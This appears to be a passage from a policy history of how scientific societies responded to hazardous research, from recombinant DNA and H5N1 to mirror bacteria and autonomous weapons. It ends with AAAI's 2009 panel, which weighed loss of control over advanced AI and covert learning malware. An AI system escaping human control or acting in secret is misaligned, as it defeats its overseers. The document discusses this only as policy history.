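According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, the plan was to create strains of bacteria so weakened that they would die almost at once outside a test tube. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, needed more than a year to make one, but with it researchers could do many of the experiments they had postponed.

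In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into detailed guidelines. Scientists who broke them could lose their grants. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal funding and resigned as head of his division after he treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without his university's approval.

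No scientific society voted on the moratorium or ran the meeting. An academy committee of well-known scientists proposed the moratorium, and NIH followed with guidelines that bound only the scientists it funded. Other scientists could ignore them, as could governments that wanted weapons. The organisers had left deliberate misuse off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was starting a secret programme to use genetic engineering in biological weapons.

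### The microbiologists go to Congress

Time reported that Asilomar had worried the public, although the scientists thought it had done the opposite. Newspapers that had ignored recombinant DNA now ran alarming headlines, and Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearing two months later. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, tried to stop the research at Harvard. Time quoted him as saying, "Something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein." Harvard and MIT suspended some of the work while eight citizens studied the question. In February 1977 the city council let it resume under rules slightly stricter than NIH's.

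Kennedy's main concern, that NIH's guidelines did not bind companies, was reasonable. In July 1976 he and Senator Jacob Javits had written to President Ford asking him to extend them to industry. Kennedy then sponsored a bill that would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*.

The American Society for Microbiology now took a leading part. It did not oppose all legislation, because its leaders also feared that each city and state would write its own rules. Its Council wanted the existing health department to run the system instead of a new commission, national rules to override local ones, and universities' own safety committees to do most of the supervising. The society's president, Harlyn Halvorson, took these proposals to Congress and brought other biological societies into the campaign.

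In September 1977 Kennedy withdrew his support for the bill, citing new evidence that the research was safer than scientists had feared. Lobbying continued over a House bill, and The Harvard Crimson reported in 1978 that a committee chairman had asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Some Harvard professors who believed the public had a right to check their research kept quiet while the university lobbied to override local rules. Congress passed none of the bills.

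The society can claim part of the credit, but new evidence probably mattered more. In June 1977, specialists in infection met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Their conclusion gave senators a defensible reason to change their minds. Universities were lobbying too. The society's particular advantage was its members' knowledge of how bacteria spread, which few of the molecular biologists at Asilomar had. Like the chemists who opposed the Geneva Protocol, it also had the easier task of blocking a measure, since Congress could leave NIH's guidelines in place by doing nothing.

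No binding federal rule therefore covered companies, although most said they would follow the guidelines voluntarily. Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA, and NIH relaxed most of its restrictions from 1978 onwards. In hindsight, Kennedy's commission would have spent much of its time licensing harmless work. But the microbiologists had started lobbying before the Falmouth meeting, when they could not be sure the work was harmless.

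Political trouble followed Berg's letter, and in March 1977 a television interviewer asked him whether he regretted it. "In that time and place it was the right thing to do," Berg replied, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?*. The guidelines lasted much longer than the moratorium. NIH (2026) did not publish a draft policy to replace them until August 2026. The new policy would cover all biological hazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

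### Screening manuscripts for weapons potential

After letters containing anthrax killed five people in autumn 2001, officials began to ask whether journals were publishing instructions for terrorists. The American Society for Microbiology had more reason than most to respond, because it published eleven journals and had run the advisory committee for Fort Detrick until 1968. It started screening manuscripts for weapons potential. It received nearly 14,000 manuscripts in 2002. A few hundred dealt with agents on the government's list of dangerous microbes and toxins, and the editors referred two of these to the publications board for further review.

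Some authors had asked to leave out methods that a terrorist might copy. The society refused, because other scientists can't check a result if they don't know how the authors got it. In February 2003, editors from leading journals agreed that they might ask for changes to a paper or decline to publish it if the likely harm outweighed the benefit.

*Biorisk Management Case Study*, an account of the society's journals, describes how the screening works now. Software searches each manuscript for words and phrases of concern, including the names of listed agents. People also answer a set of questions about possible misuse. The editor-in-chief reviews any manuscript that causes concern and may consult a committee that includes current and former members of the government's biosecurity advisory board. The journals have never rejected or redacted a manuscript because of these concerns, though they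 have published some with an editorial explaining the issue.

In more than twenty years of screening for dangerous manuscripts, the journals have refused none, possibly because such manuscripts are rare. Some authors may also have censored themselves or submitted their work elsewhere, though no figures exist on how many did. But the journals see a paper only after the experiment is over, when a dangerous microbe may already exist and the authors have often described it to colleagues at a conference. Refusing the paper then would not make the laboratory any safer.

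Other journals have occasionally withheld information. In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published a report of what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, but left out its genetic sequence because no antitoxin was known to work against it. *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* (Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, 2014), published in the microbiologists' own journal *mBio*, explains that open data helps other scientists but can also help people who want to misuse the work. The sequence became public after further tests showed that an existing antitoxin worked. Redaction made sense in this case because it lasted only until that question was answered.

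National academies tried to reach scientists earlier, through codes of conduct. In 2005, 68 of them endorsed principles under which scientists should consider how others might misuse their research, according to Scoop's *International Scientists Call To Do No Harm* (2005). The principles were meant as a basis for codes that other organisations would write, so the academies did not have to decide which experiments were unacceptable.

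### The H5N1 papers

That question came up in 2011, when two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. H5N1 rarely infected people, but nearly 60 per cent of those with confirmed infections had died. Both teams, funded partly by NIH, wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic.

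Two research teams modified bird flu viruses so that they could spread through the air between ferrets. One team sent its paper to *Science*, which belongs to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and the other sent its paper to *Nature*. In December 2011, the US biosecurity advisory board asked the journals to publish the conclusions without the methods. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in research that could make bird flu spread more easily between mammals.

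At a biodefence meeting that the American Society for Microbiology held in Washington in February, Fouchier explained that ferrets infected through the air had not died, contrary to what many people had assumed. The board reviewed revised papers in March and changed its mind, backing full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Its members had new information, and officials had found no practical way to share the methods only with scientists who needed them. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June, after the Dutch government had required Fouchier to get an export licence.

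The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. Unlike the attempt to restrict publication, it held, and governments used the time to write new rules for funding such research. But the researchers had stopped to calm the public and explain the benefits of their work, and they always intended to resume it, so the pause doesn't show whether they would have given up an experiment for good.

### When microbiologists disagreed about their own experiments

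In summer 2014, a series of accidents at US government laboratories reopened the argument. One of them may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax. Scientists who met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, issued a statement urging researchers to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic germs until someone had credibly estimated the risks. More than 300 people eventually signed it. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied in a statement with more than 200 signatures that the work could be done safely in laboratories and was essential for understanding disease.

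Both groups included distinguished microbiologists, so the American Society for Microbiology would have angered many members by endorsing either statement. *mBio* published arguments from both sides. The government settled the immediate question in October 2014 by pausing funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. In December 2017, it replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

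The society generally accepted this kind of oversight. Commenting on proposed changes in November 2022, ASM (2022) praised the biosecurity board's willingness to revise the rules while stressing the value of advanced research on microbes. (The society now goes by its initials.)

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) reacted much more strongly after May 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that give a microbe more harmful properties. NIH suspended dozens of grants. That July, ASM (2025) complained on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions covered standard tuberculosis experiments that laboratories had done safely for more than 40 years. ASM had a good case, because tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, which makes it an odd priority for preventing the next pandemic.

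The letter does not seem to have had much effect. According to the Chinese magazine 科技导报, the government had suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, and these were still suspended when it published a permanent policy in July 2026. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the old rules applied to a limited list of pathogens, while the new ones depend on the possible consequences of the research.

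The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ends federal funding for experiments with a "substantial risk" of any of seven kinds of result, such as making a microbe spread more easily, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. The result must also be capable of causing serious harm to society. If an experiment "could potentially" have such a result, an independent panel must review it first. Scientists must stop and report within 24 hours if they think their work has gone beyond what the policy allows. Those who fail to recognise and report an unexpected result can lose their current grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

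ASM (2026) called the distinction between the two categories ambiguous. This is its strongest criticism, because an experiment's category determines whether the government bans or reviews it, and two competent biologists could easily disagree about the category. Some people who had wanted stricter rules were also unhappy. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch told 科技导报 that the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice.

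In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, said the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research. But better facilities would not satisfy critics who think a few experiments are too dangerous to do anywhere. Some critics also doubt that ASM is a neutral judge. Biosafety Now's *More ASM propaganda* points out that ASM is a major publisher as well as a learned society. Its members also depend on the grants in question. These interests are a reason to be more sceptical when ASM says existing oversight is good enough, but they don't make its criticism of the definitions wrong.

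In 1977 the society helped stop a bill in Congress, which left the existing rules in place. In 2025 the president could change the rules without Congress, and the society had to persuade the same administration to reverse the change. Many people also believed that COVID-19 had come from a laboratory. The Falmouth meeting had reassured senators about *E. coli*, but the society could offer no similar reassurance about the pandemic's origins.

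### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in ways that the resulting person could pass on to their children. The main danger is to that person and their descendants. Academies from several countries held a meeting in December 2015, and the organisers said it would be irresponsible to proceed until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. Most of his colleagues condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

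Scientists had clearly stated the norm against implanting edited embryos, but He Jiankui ignored it. He needed only a small team and a fertility clinic's help, and no funder was in a position to stop him. China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021. In the United States, Congress has blocked the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that involve implanting them since 2015, by renewing a clause in its annual spending bills.

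In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy, together with an industry group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable human gene editing. Societies rarely lead such a call. These two had a practical reason, because another scandal over embryos could frighten patients and regulators away from their members' work, much as anthropologists with no part in Project Camelot lost their research visas because of it. Most of those members use gene editing to treat patients who are already ill, without affecting the patients' children, and that same month doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby with an editing therapy made for him alone.

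Most of these societies' members would therefore give up very little under the moratorium, and the people it might restrain were mostly outside the societies. By the end of 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, had raised about $30 million from private investors to study embryo editing. It promised not to proceed unless the research showed the method was safe, but it did not need the societies' permission or their members' grants. No government appears to have adopted the ten-year term, though many countries already prohibit the practice.

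### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves, but life almost always uses only one. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024 an international group of 38 scientists warned in *Science* that people's immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism, and that the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through people, crops and wild animals.

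The warning carried weight partly because several of the scientists behind it had, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI), once hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. In JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria*, they wrote that they could think of "no beneficial application" that would justify the risk, but recommended that research on individual mirror molecules continue, since these might make useful drugs. TSL, a British plant-science laboratory, reported that the group also wanted researchers to stop any current attempts to create mirror bacteria and funders to refuse to support such work.

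Nobody can make mirror bacteria yet. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) suggests it might be possible in ten to thirty years. The danger is also uncertain. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), an article in the Royal Society of Biology's magazine, reports simulations suggesting that few existing antibiotics would work against the bacteria, but weaker evidence that they could evade the immune system. Researchers could test some of this with mirror molecules, without building anything that could reproduce.

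Scientific societies have mostly hosted discussions. The Royal Society of Biology held one, and GCBR Organization Updates (2026) lists another at the American Association of Immunologists' meeting. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert in London, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not declared a moratorium. The wording he proposed covered only research that would lead directly to mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, but it cannot impose one.

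Funders have moved faster, and they had more past support to reverse. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a project that aimed to build mirror cells. Several American funders have since said they will not pay for such work. British funders have been more cautious about ruling it out. The government's research agency lists mirror biology as a field with a risk of misuse. Wellcome's *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy* requires researchers to assess and justify the risks but does not forbid the research.

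The US government's 2026 policy forbids federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms, which a six-word footnote adds to the list of prohibited work. The policy does not stop private companies from trying to create them, but an institution that takes federal money must report such research even when someone else pays for it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association agreed in a joint statement that nobody should ever create these organisms. Neither is a government, but this agreement between American and Chinese experts is encouraging.

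It is harder to decide how far short of a living mirror organism scientists should stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would help companies manufacture useful mirror molecules, but it would also bring scientists much closer to making a mirror cell. Fady told Ireland he would prefer that nobody made a mirror ribosome, but could accept it if nobody then put it into a cell. At a panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher argued for a few narrow red lines instead of sweeping global rules. Narrow red lines are easier to agree on, but they leave researchers free to complete most of the steps toward a mirror cell.

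### Why restraint sometimes held

Four conditions help to explain these differences.

| Research | Who could do it | Main funder's power | Safer alternative | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small number of laboratories | Strong, through NIH | Weakened bacteria | Until the Asilomar meeting |
| H5N1 transmission, 2012–13 | A few dozen flu researchers | Strong, mainly through NIH | Other flu research | 60 days, extended to a year |
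| Heritable genome editing | Many fertility clinics, with expert help | Weak | Testing embryos, for most couples | Ten years, proposed in 2025 |
| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet | Strong for public money only | Mirror molecules | None, but open to new evidence |

The first two pauses were easier to organise because few people were involved. Researchers knew one another, and a laboratory that kept going would have had trouble hiding it. A time limit also made researchers more willing to agree, because no one had to give up a career. The risk of a time limit is that everyone can wait for the deadline and then resume the same experiment. The recombinant DNA moratorium avoided this because scientists used the delay to develop weakened bacteria and safety rules.

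Funders' power probably mattered most after initial enthusiasm for a pause faded, because NIH could take away a scientist's grants, while a society could revoke only a membership. But funders do not control people who can find money elsewhere, as He Jiankui showed in 2018.

Scientists also seem to accept a restriction more readily if it doesn't affect their ordinary work. ASM objected to the broad categories in the 2026 policy, which could affect laboratories studying common diseases. But its statement did not mention the ban on funding mirror organisms, which no member was known to be making.

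## What have AI societies done about autonomous weapons?

Of the five main AI and computing bodies, only the European Association for AI (EurAI) is known to have taken a stand on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Thousands of researchers, including current and past presidents of AI societies, have signed letters against these weapons. Mirror bacteria are easier for biologists to give up because they don't exist yet, whereas much of the technology for autonomous weapons already existed when AI researchers began to argue about them.

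### A rule, a debate and a letter

In February 2013 Human Rights Watch asked Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, to support a new campaign against "killer robots". In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Russell recalled suggesting, as a first step, a professional code for computer scientists with a rule such as "Do not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans." This was much clearer than the physicists' failed amendment about harm to mankind, because it specified an activity. No AI society is known to have adopted the rule, and a society could have done little to a member who broke it.

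The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's largest membership society, held a debate on autonomous weapons at its January 2015 conference in Austin, Texas. Stephen Goose, who directed Human Rights Watch's arms division, spoke for a ban. In *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* (Goose, 2015), he reminded members that their charter promotes the "responsible use" of AI and said a statement from AAAI against the weapons would be "extremely influential".

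On 28 July 2015, without waiting for the societies to act, Russell and Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, released an open letter at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Buenos Aires. It called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The signatories thought such weapons were feasible within years and that an arms race was almost inevitable if one major power developed them. According to Stop Killer Robots' summary of the letter, *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015), the weapons might need no rare materials, so armies could mass-produce them cheaply and terrorists could buy them on the black market.

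The letter's signatories also feared that the public would turn against all of AI if some researchers built weapons. Anthropologists had a similar worry after Project Camelot. The signatories compared AI researchers to the chemists and biologists who had supported treaties against chemical and biological weapons. This comparison was generous to chemists, because American chemists had campaigned against the Geneva Protocol.

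More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed the open letter on autonomous weapons by its launch, according to *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015). Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that helped organise the letter. Russell later reported that 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 other people had signed. Fourteen of the early signatories were current or past presidents of AI and robotics organisations, including AAAI and IJCAI, but they signed as individuals.

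### Why AAAI preferred to host debates

A panel at the same conference discussed whether anyone could speak for the field as a whole. In December 2015 a newsletter for AI researchers published *Who Speaks for AI?* (Eaton, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), a collection of short essays by most of the panellists and several other leading figures. They agreed on little except the need to explain AI better to the public.

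Tom Dietterich, then AAAI's president, thought that a membership society had the best claim to speak for AI researchers. But he saw no consensus among them on military uses, and concluded that AAAI's responsibility was to organise debates and workshops. He wanted its new ethics committee to write papers that summarised the arguments and presented every position fairly.

Barbara Grosz, a former AAAI president, had signed the open letter but did not want the societies to take a similar position. "Which members get to decide what the society thinks and on what basis?" she asked. She suggested that members who wanted political action work with organizations set up for it, such as the Union of Concerned Scientists. Joel Primack had given physicists much the same advice in 1974. AAAI's president-elect, Subbarao Kambhampati, also preferred holding debates to taking positions. He was unhappy that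 so much of the press coverage of the Buenos Aires conference had been about weapons.

Russell answered the usual objections. He wrote that a clear, democratic procedure could reduce the risk of alienating members, that common sense could keep a society within its expertise, and that merely advocating a policy would not usurp the government's role. He pointed to the American Medical Association's rule against taking part in executions. He also argued that a society that stays neutral is responsible for the predictable results.

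His point about procedure was a good one, but someone had to run the vote. Dietterich said there was no consensus, while Russell later claimed that the letter's signatories included almost the entire leadership of the field. Leaders and ordinary members may well have disagreed, as they did in the American Psychological Association. Peter Stone, another contributor, proposed surveying members on topics like this. AAAI does not seem to have held a vote on autonomous weapons, so it is hard to say whether its neutrality reflected its members' views or only its officers' caution.

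### What the other bodies did

| Body | What it did | Known position on a ban |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI | Held a debate in 2015, after which its president recommended more debates | None found |
| Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | Printed both sides in its magazine in 2015 and held a webinar in 2024 | None found |
| IEEE, the engineers' institute | Was drafting a policy in 2022 | Outcome unclear |
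| IJCAI | Provided the venue for the letters of 2015 and 2017 | None found |
| EurAI | Joined a pledge against the weapons in 2018 | Opposed to the weapons |

In 2015, AAAI's president explained why it was not taking a position on autonomous weapons. This is better evidence that it took none than a failed search would be, since a position that nobody has found may still exist.

IJCAI is run by trustees, which makes it closer to a conference foundation than to a society. Michael Wooldridge, its president from 2015, criticised the AI societies for their "deafening" silence on claims that AI might destroy humanity. On autonomous weapons, however, he saw some merit in the argument that condemning them would be political, and he wanted societies to concentrate on explaining what AI could and could not do.

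The ACM's magazine published Goose's case for a ban alongside a reply from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. Moshe Vardi, the magazine's editor, wrote in *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that he believed this was the first time computing researchers had publicly grappled with an issue of such weight. But they had fought over software for the Star Wars missile defense program in the 1980s, which Vardi had apparently forgotten or thought less important.

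Russell still wanted the societies to take a position. In 2022 he wrote that he was starting to set up an ACM task force on autonomous weapons, but it is unclear what became of it. In April 2024 the ACM's US policy committee held a webinar on how armed forces use and control these weapons. *Death by Algorithm* (2024), the ACM's announcement of the webinar, listed speakers including a retired Air Force general, a retired Army colonel who had been a military lawyer, and Arkin, but none of the best-known advocates of a ban. It noted that no broad binding agreement governed the weapons and did not say whether one should.

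### The 2017 letter and the 2018 pledge

In August 2017, at the IJCAI conference in Melbourne, Walsh released a second letter, signed by 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind. They asked governments at the United Nations to find a way to protect everyone from autonomous weapons, but did not explicitly demand a ban. A new UN expert group was due to hold its first meeting the day the letter came out, but the UN had cancelled the meeting because some countries had not paid their contributions.

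The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) is a promise that does not depend on governments. The people and organisations that signed it agreed to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons. It has more than 5,200 signatures. EurAI, a federation of national AI societies, signed as an organisation, as did the Swedish AI Society and DeepMind.

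EurAI's decision to sign is the clearest stand any of these bodies has taken, but it required little of the association. EurAI does not make weapons, and its signature did not bind the thousands of researchers in its member societies. Nobody checks whether signatories keep their word.

The pledge resembles the one the Göttingen physicists made in 1957, but withholding help is harder in AI because much of what an autonomous weapon needs is ordinary civilian technology. Software that helps a drone find a lost hiker can also help it find a soldier, and the researcher who published the method may never know it was used that way. Arkin warned his colleagues that somebody would eventually put any useful research into a military system, and that refusing military funding did not absolve them.

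### The KAIST boycott

The campaign's most concrete result came from about fifty researchers who threatened to boycott KAIST, a leading public university in South Korea. In February 2018 The Korea Times had reported that KAIST was working with the defence company Hanwha Systems on AI for weapons. According to Hsu's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*, the newspaper's examples included an AI-based missile, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters.

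Walsh and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots each wrote to KAIST's president, Sung-chul Shin. As far as Russell knew, neither got an answer. After two weeks Walsh proposed a boycott, and more than 50 researchers from 30 countries joined, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. They said they would not collaborate with any part of KAIST until its president assured them that the new centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

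This time Shin replied quickly. In early April he said that KAIST did not intend to develop lethal autonomous weapons or killer robots, and the researchers called off the boycott.

Hsu's headline overstates what the boycott achieved. KAIST did not cancel its contract with Hanwha, though Russell said its statement was the best result the researchers could have hoped for short of cancellation. KAIST said the centre would work on command systems, navigation for large undersea vehicles, pilot training and object recognition. An autonomous weapon would also need object recognition, and the agreement gave outsiders no way to inspect the work. If KAIST had never planned to build such weapons, as Shin's statement implied, the boycott produced a public promise and perhaps some caution about future projects, but did not change KAIST's plans.

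The threat to boycott KAIST was credible because the signatories could turn down invitations to Korea without a council's approval or a funder's help, and few of them would have suffered much from doing so. KAIST had more to lose, because research universities depend on foreign co-authors, visitors and their reputation. The boycott would also have hurt departments that had nothing to do with weapons, which gave their professors a reason to complain to the president. And he could meet the signatories' demand without closing the centre.

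The earlier letters probably helped. Russell usually had misgivings about boycotts, but he thought this one was appropriate because AI researchers had already shown broad agreement about the weapons. A boycott would be much less likely to work against Hanwha itself or an army laboratory, because neither relies on visiting professors.

At UN talks in Geneva the following week, Human Rights Watch cited the boycott and a protest by thousands of Google employees as evidence that people found autonomous weapons repugnant. It told diplomats that KAIST had rejected the weapons on ethical grounds, but did not mention that the contract was still in force.

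### Could machines behave better than soldiers?

Arkin made the best-known argument against a ban from within the field in *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, published in Communications of the ACM. He wrote that soldiers have always killed civilians, and that modern combat puts them under more pressure than anyone can be expected to bear. A robot, he argued, does not feel fear or anger, and it need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It might also avoid forcing new information to fit what it already expects, a mistake that contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

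Arkin thought robots should fight alongside human troops who could override them, rather than replace those troops. He would have restricted the robots to narrow missions in wars between states, such as clearing rooms or countering snipers. He supported a moratorium on developing and deploying them until research showed whether they could outperform soldiers. He and the campaigners therefore agreed that armies should not use the weapons yet, but disagreed about whether a treaty should ban them before anyone knew what they could do.

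Vardi doubted the arguments both for and against a ban. He thought weapons designers would mainly try to make their products deadlier, with protecting civilians only a minor goal. But he also found the word "autonomous" too vague to support a ban, because people and machines already share the decisions that lead to an attack.

Russell accepted that machines might learn to identify targets better than people do, but he objected that Arkin assumed armies would use autonomous weapons about as often as remotely piloted drones, and against the same kinds of target. If the weapons became cheap enough for many more groups to use, civilian deaths could rise even if each attack was more accurate. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues add that a country that risks fewer of its own soldiers will face less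 opposition at home to starting a war. They also expect an arms race to bring security restrictions on AI research, which gives researchers a selfish reason to care about these weapons.

Arkin's case is strongest for the limited missions he described, but it is a weak forecast of what armies will do. Goose had warned that a military that owned the weapons would be tempted to use them outside those missions in the heat of battle. Russell cites a 2021 UN report that Turkish-made Kargu drones "hunted down" retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, despite an arms embargo. How autonomously the drones were operating is disputed, but this was not the careful use Arkin had in mind.

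Governments that opposed a ban could also find experts who agreed with them. *Autonomous Weapons Gain Support* reported that an official US commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, recommended against a global ban. No large AI society had held a vote, so nobody could show which experts were more representative.

### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a few objectors can block any decision. Scientists took part from the first meeting, in May 2014, which opened with a debate between Arkin and Noel Sharkey, according to Robohub's *Ron Arkin and Noel Sharkey debate lethal autonomous weapons at UN* (2014). Sharkey, a British computer scientist, was a prominent campaigner for a ban.

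In 2015 the organisers invited Russell to explain what was technically possible. Campaigners had been saying that the weapons might arrive in 20 or 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". He told the diplomats that all the components existed. Then he tried to appeal to their countries' self-interest, arguing that a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could carry enough explosive to kill someone. A shipping container might hold a million of them, he said, so a few people could commit mass murder cheaply. The talk pleased the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela but not the Americans or the British.

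Russell modelled this argument on the one scientists made to President Johnson about biological weapons in 1966. But the biological weapons Nixon gave up were ones his officials thought had little military use, and American and Russian officials have not reached that conclusion about autonomous weapons.

Russell and the Future of Life Institute made *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of such quadcopters, and showed it at the talks in November 2017. The Russian ambassador angrily told Russell that the weapons were 25 or 30 years away. In August 2018 the institute addressed the delegates again, on behalf of nearly 4,000 researchers. In a note on its *2018 Statement to United Nations on Behalf of LAWS Open Letter Signatories* (2018), the institute wrote that the meeting reached no conclusions.

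In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of a ban to his house to look for a compromise. One idea was to prohibit only small weapons aimed at people, by setting a minimum weight and explosive charge. An 1868 declaration against exploding projectiles of less than 400 grams was a precedent. Under such a limit, the major powers could have kept their autonomous submarines and aircraft. Russell thought this would be better than nothing, but worried that it would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill, and that manufacturers would keep pressing for a lower limit.

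By September 2026 delegates had agreed on elements of a possible text, and more than 70 countries said they were ready to negotiate a binding treaty, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). At a review conference that November, after five days of talks ending on the 21st, the 128 member countries agreed that their expert group would spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, explained that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

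The group will also decide later whether to recommend a binding treaty or a voluntary framework. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this outcome mainly to the United States, which favoured voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing law was enough. The campaigners counted 98 countries that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss government described the result as a significant step forward, while Tegmark called it an "empty agreement".

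### What the researchers' advocacy achieved

AI researchers did little to put autonomous weapons on the UN's agenda. Human Rights Watch published its first report on them in November 2012 and helped launch an international campaign the following April. Governments agreed to hold talks in November 2013, twenty months before AI researchers published their open letter. But a smaller group of roboticists and ethicists had been campaigning since 2009, and a few hundred scientists had signed its statement.

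The phrase "meaningful human control" in the July 2015 letter came from the talks. In January 2015, Goose had told AAAI that it had emerged as a central theme of the 2014 meetings.

AI researchers' clearest contribution was to make the weapons seem real. When Russell and his colleagues said that the technology was available, diplomats found it harder to treat the subject as science fiction, although the Russian ambassador still did. The letters also drew heavy press coverage. Both may have helped more countries decide, but the campaign, the Red Cross and the UN secretary-general were pressing them too. About 30 countries explicitly supported a ban in both 2018 and 2022. Many more came out for binding rules afterwards, when armies were using AI in Ukraine and Gaza, and those wars probably persuaded more governments than the letters had.

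There is little sign that the advocacy changed what the major military powers did. The United States and Russia opposed a binding treaty in 2021 and again in 2026, and no government is known to have cancelled a weapon because AI researchers objected. A stand by AAAI or the ACM might not have changed that, since the same governments resisted the Red Cross and most of the treaty's other members. But those governments would have found it harder to say that the experts were divided.

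After the review conference, Tegmark urged the countries that wanted a treaty to negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did with anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s. Those countries could then outvote or ignore the objectors. But the United States and Russia never joined the landmine treaty, and they could stay out of this one too.

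## What have AI societies done about hazardous AI research?

AI research can also cause harm outside military use, because someone may misuse a published method or developers may lose control of an advanced system. In 2008, AAAI set up a panel to consider such dangers, and the panel saw no emergency. NeurIPS has gone further since 2020 by requiring authors to address the risks of their own work, even though it has no voting members.

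### A panel at Asilomar

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft commissioned the panel as AAAI's president and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. It had 25 members, many of them leading researchers. According to AAAI, they were to consider whether machines might surpass human intelligence, respond to fears of losing control of them, and discuss whether research guidelines would be useful. In February 2009, after months of emails and calls, most of the members met at Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on rules for recombinant DNA in 1975.

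The chairs had chosen the site partly for its symbolism, but they thought the two situations were different. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) explains that the biologists had met during a moratorium to deal with a sudden advance. AI researchers, by contrast, openly called their own field's progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace".

Most members doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, or a large-scale loss of control. One subgroup wanted to tell the public how unlikely these outcomes were. Even so, the members thought researchers should find better ways to verify how complex systems will behave. Some also wanted a clearer definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could study its likelihood. Another subgroup worried that criminals or hostile governments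 might build malware that could learn about its victims and act in secret. The chairs knew of no such case, but members favoured working on defences before one occurred.

Horvitz and Selman proposed no limits on research. Their August 2009 report was interim, and AAAI's website does not list a final version.

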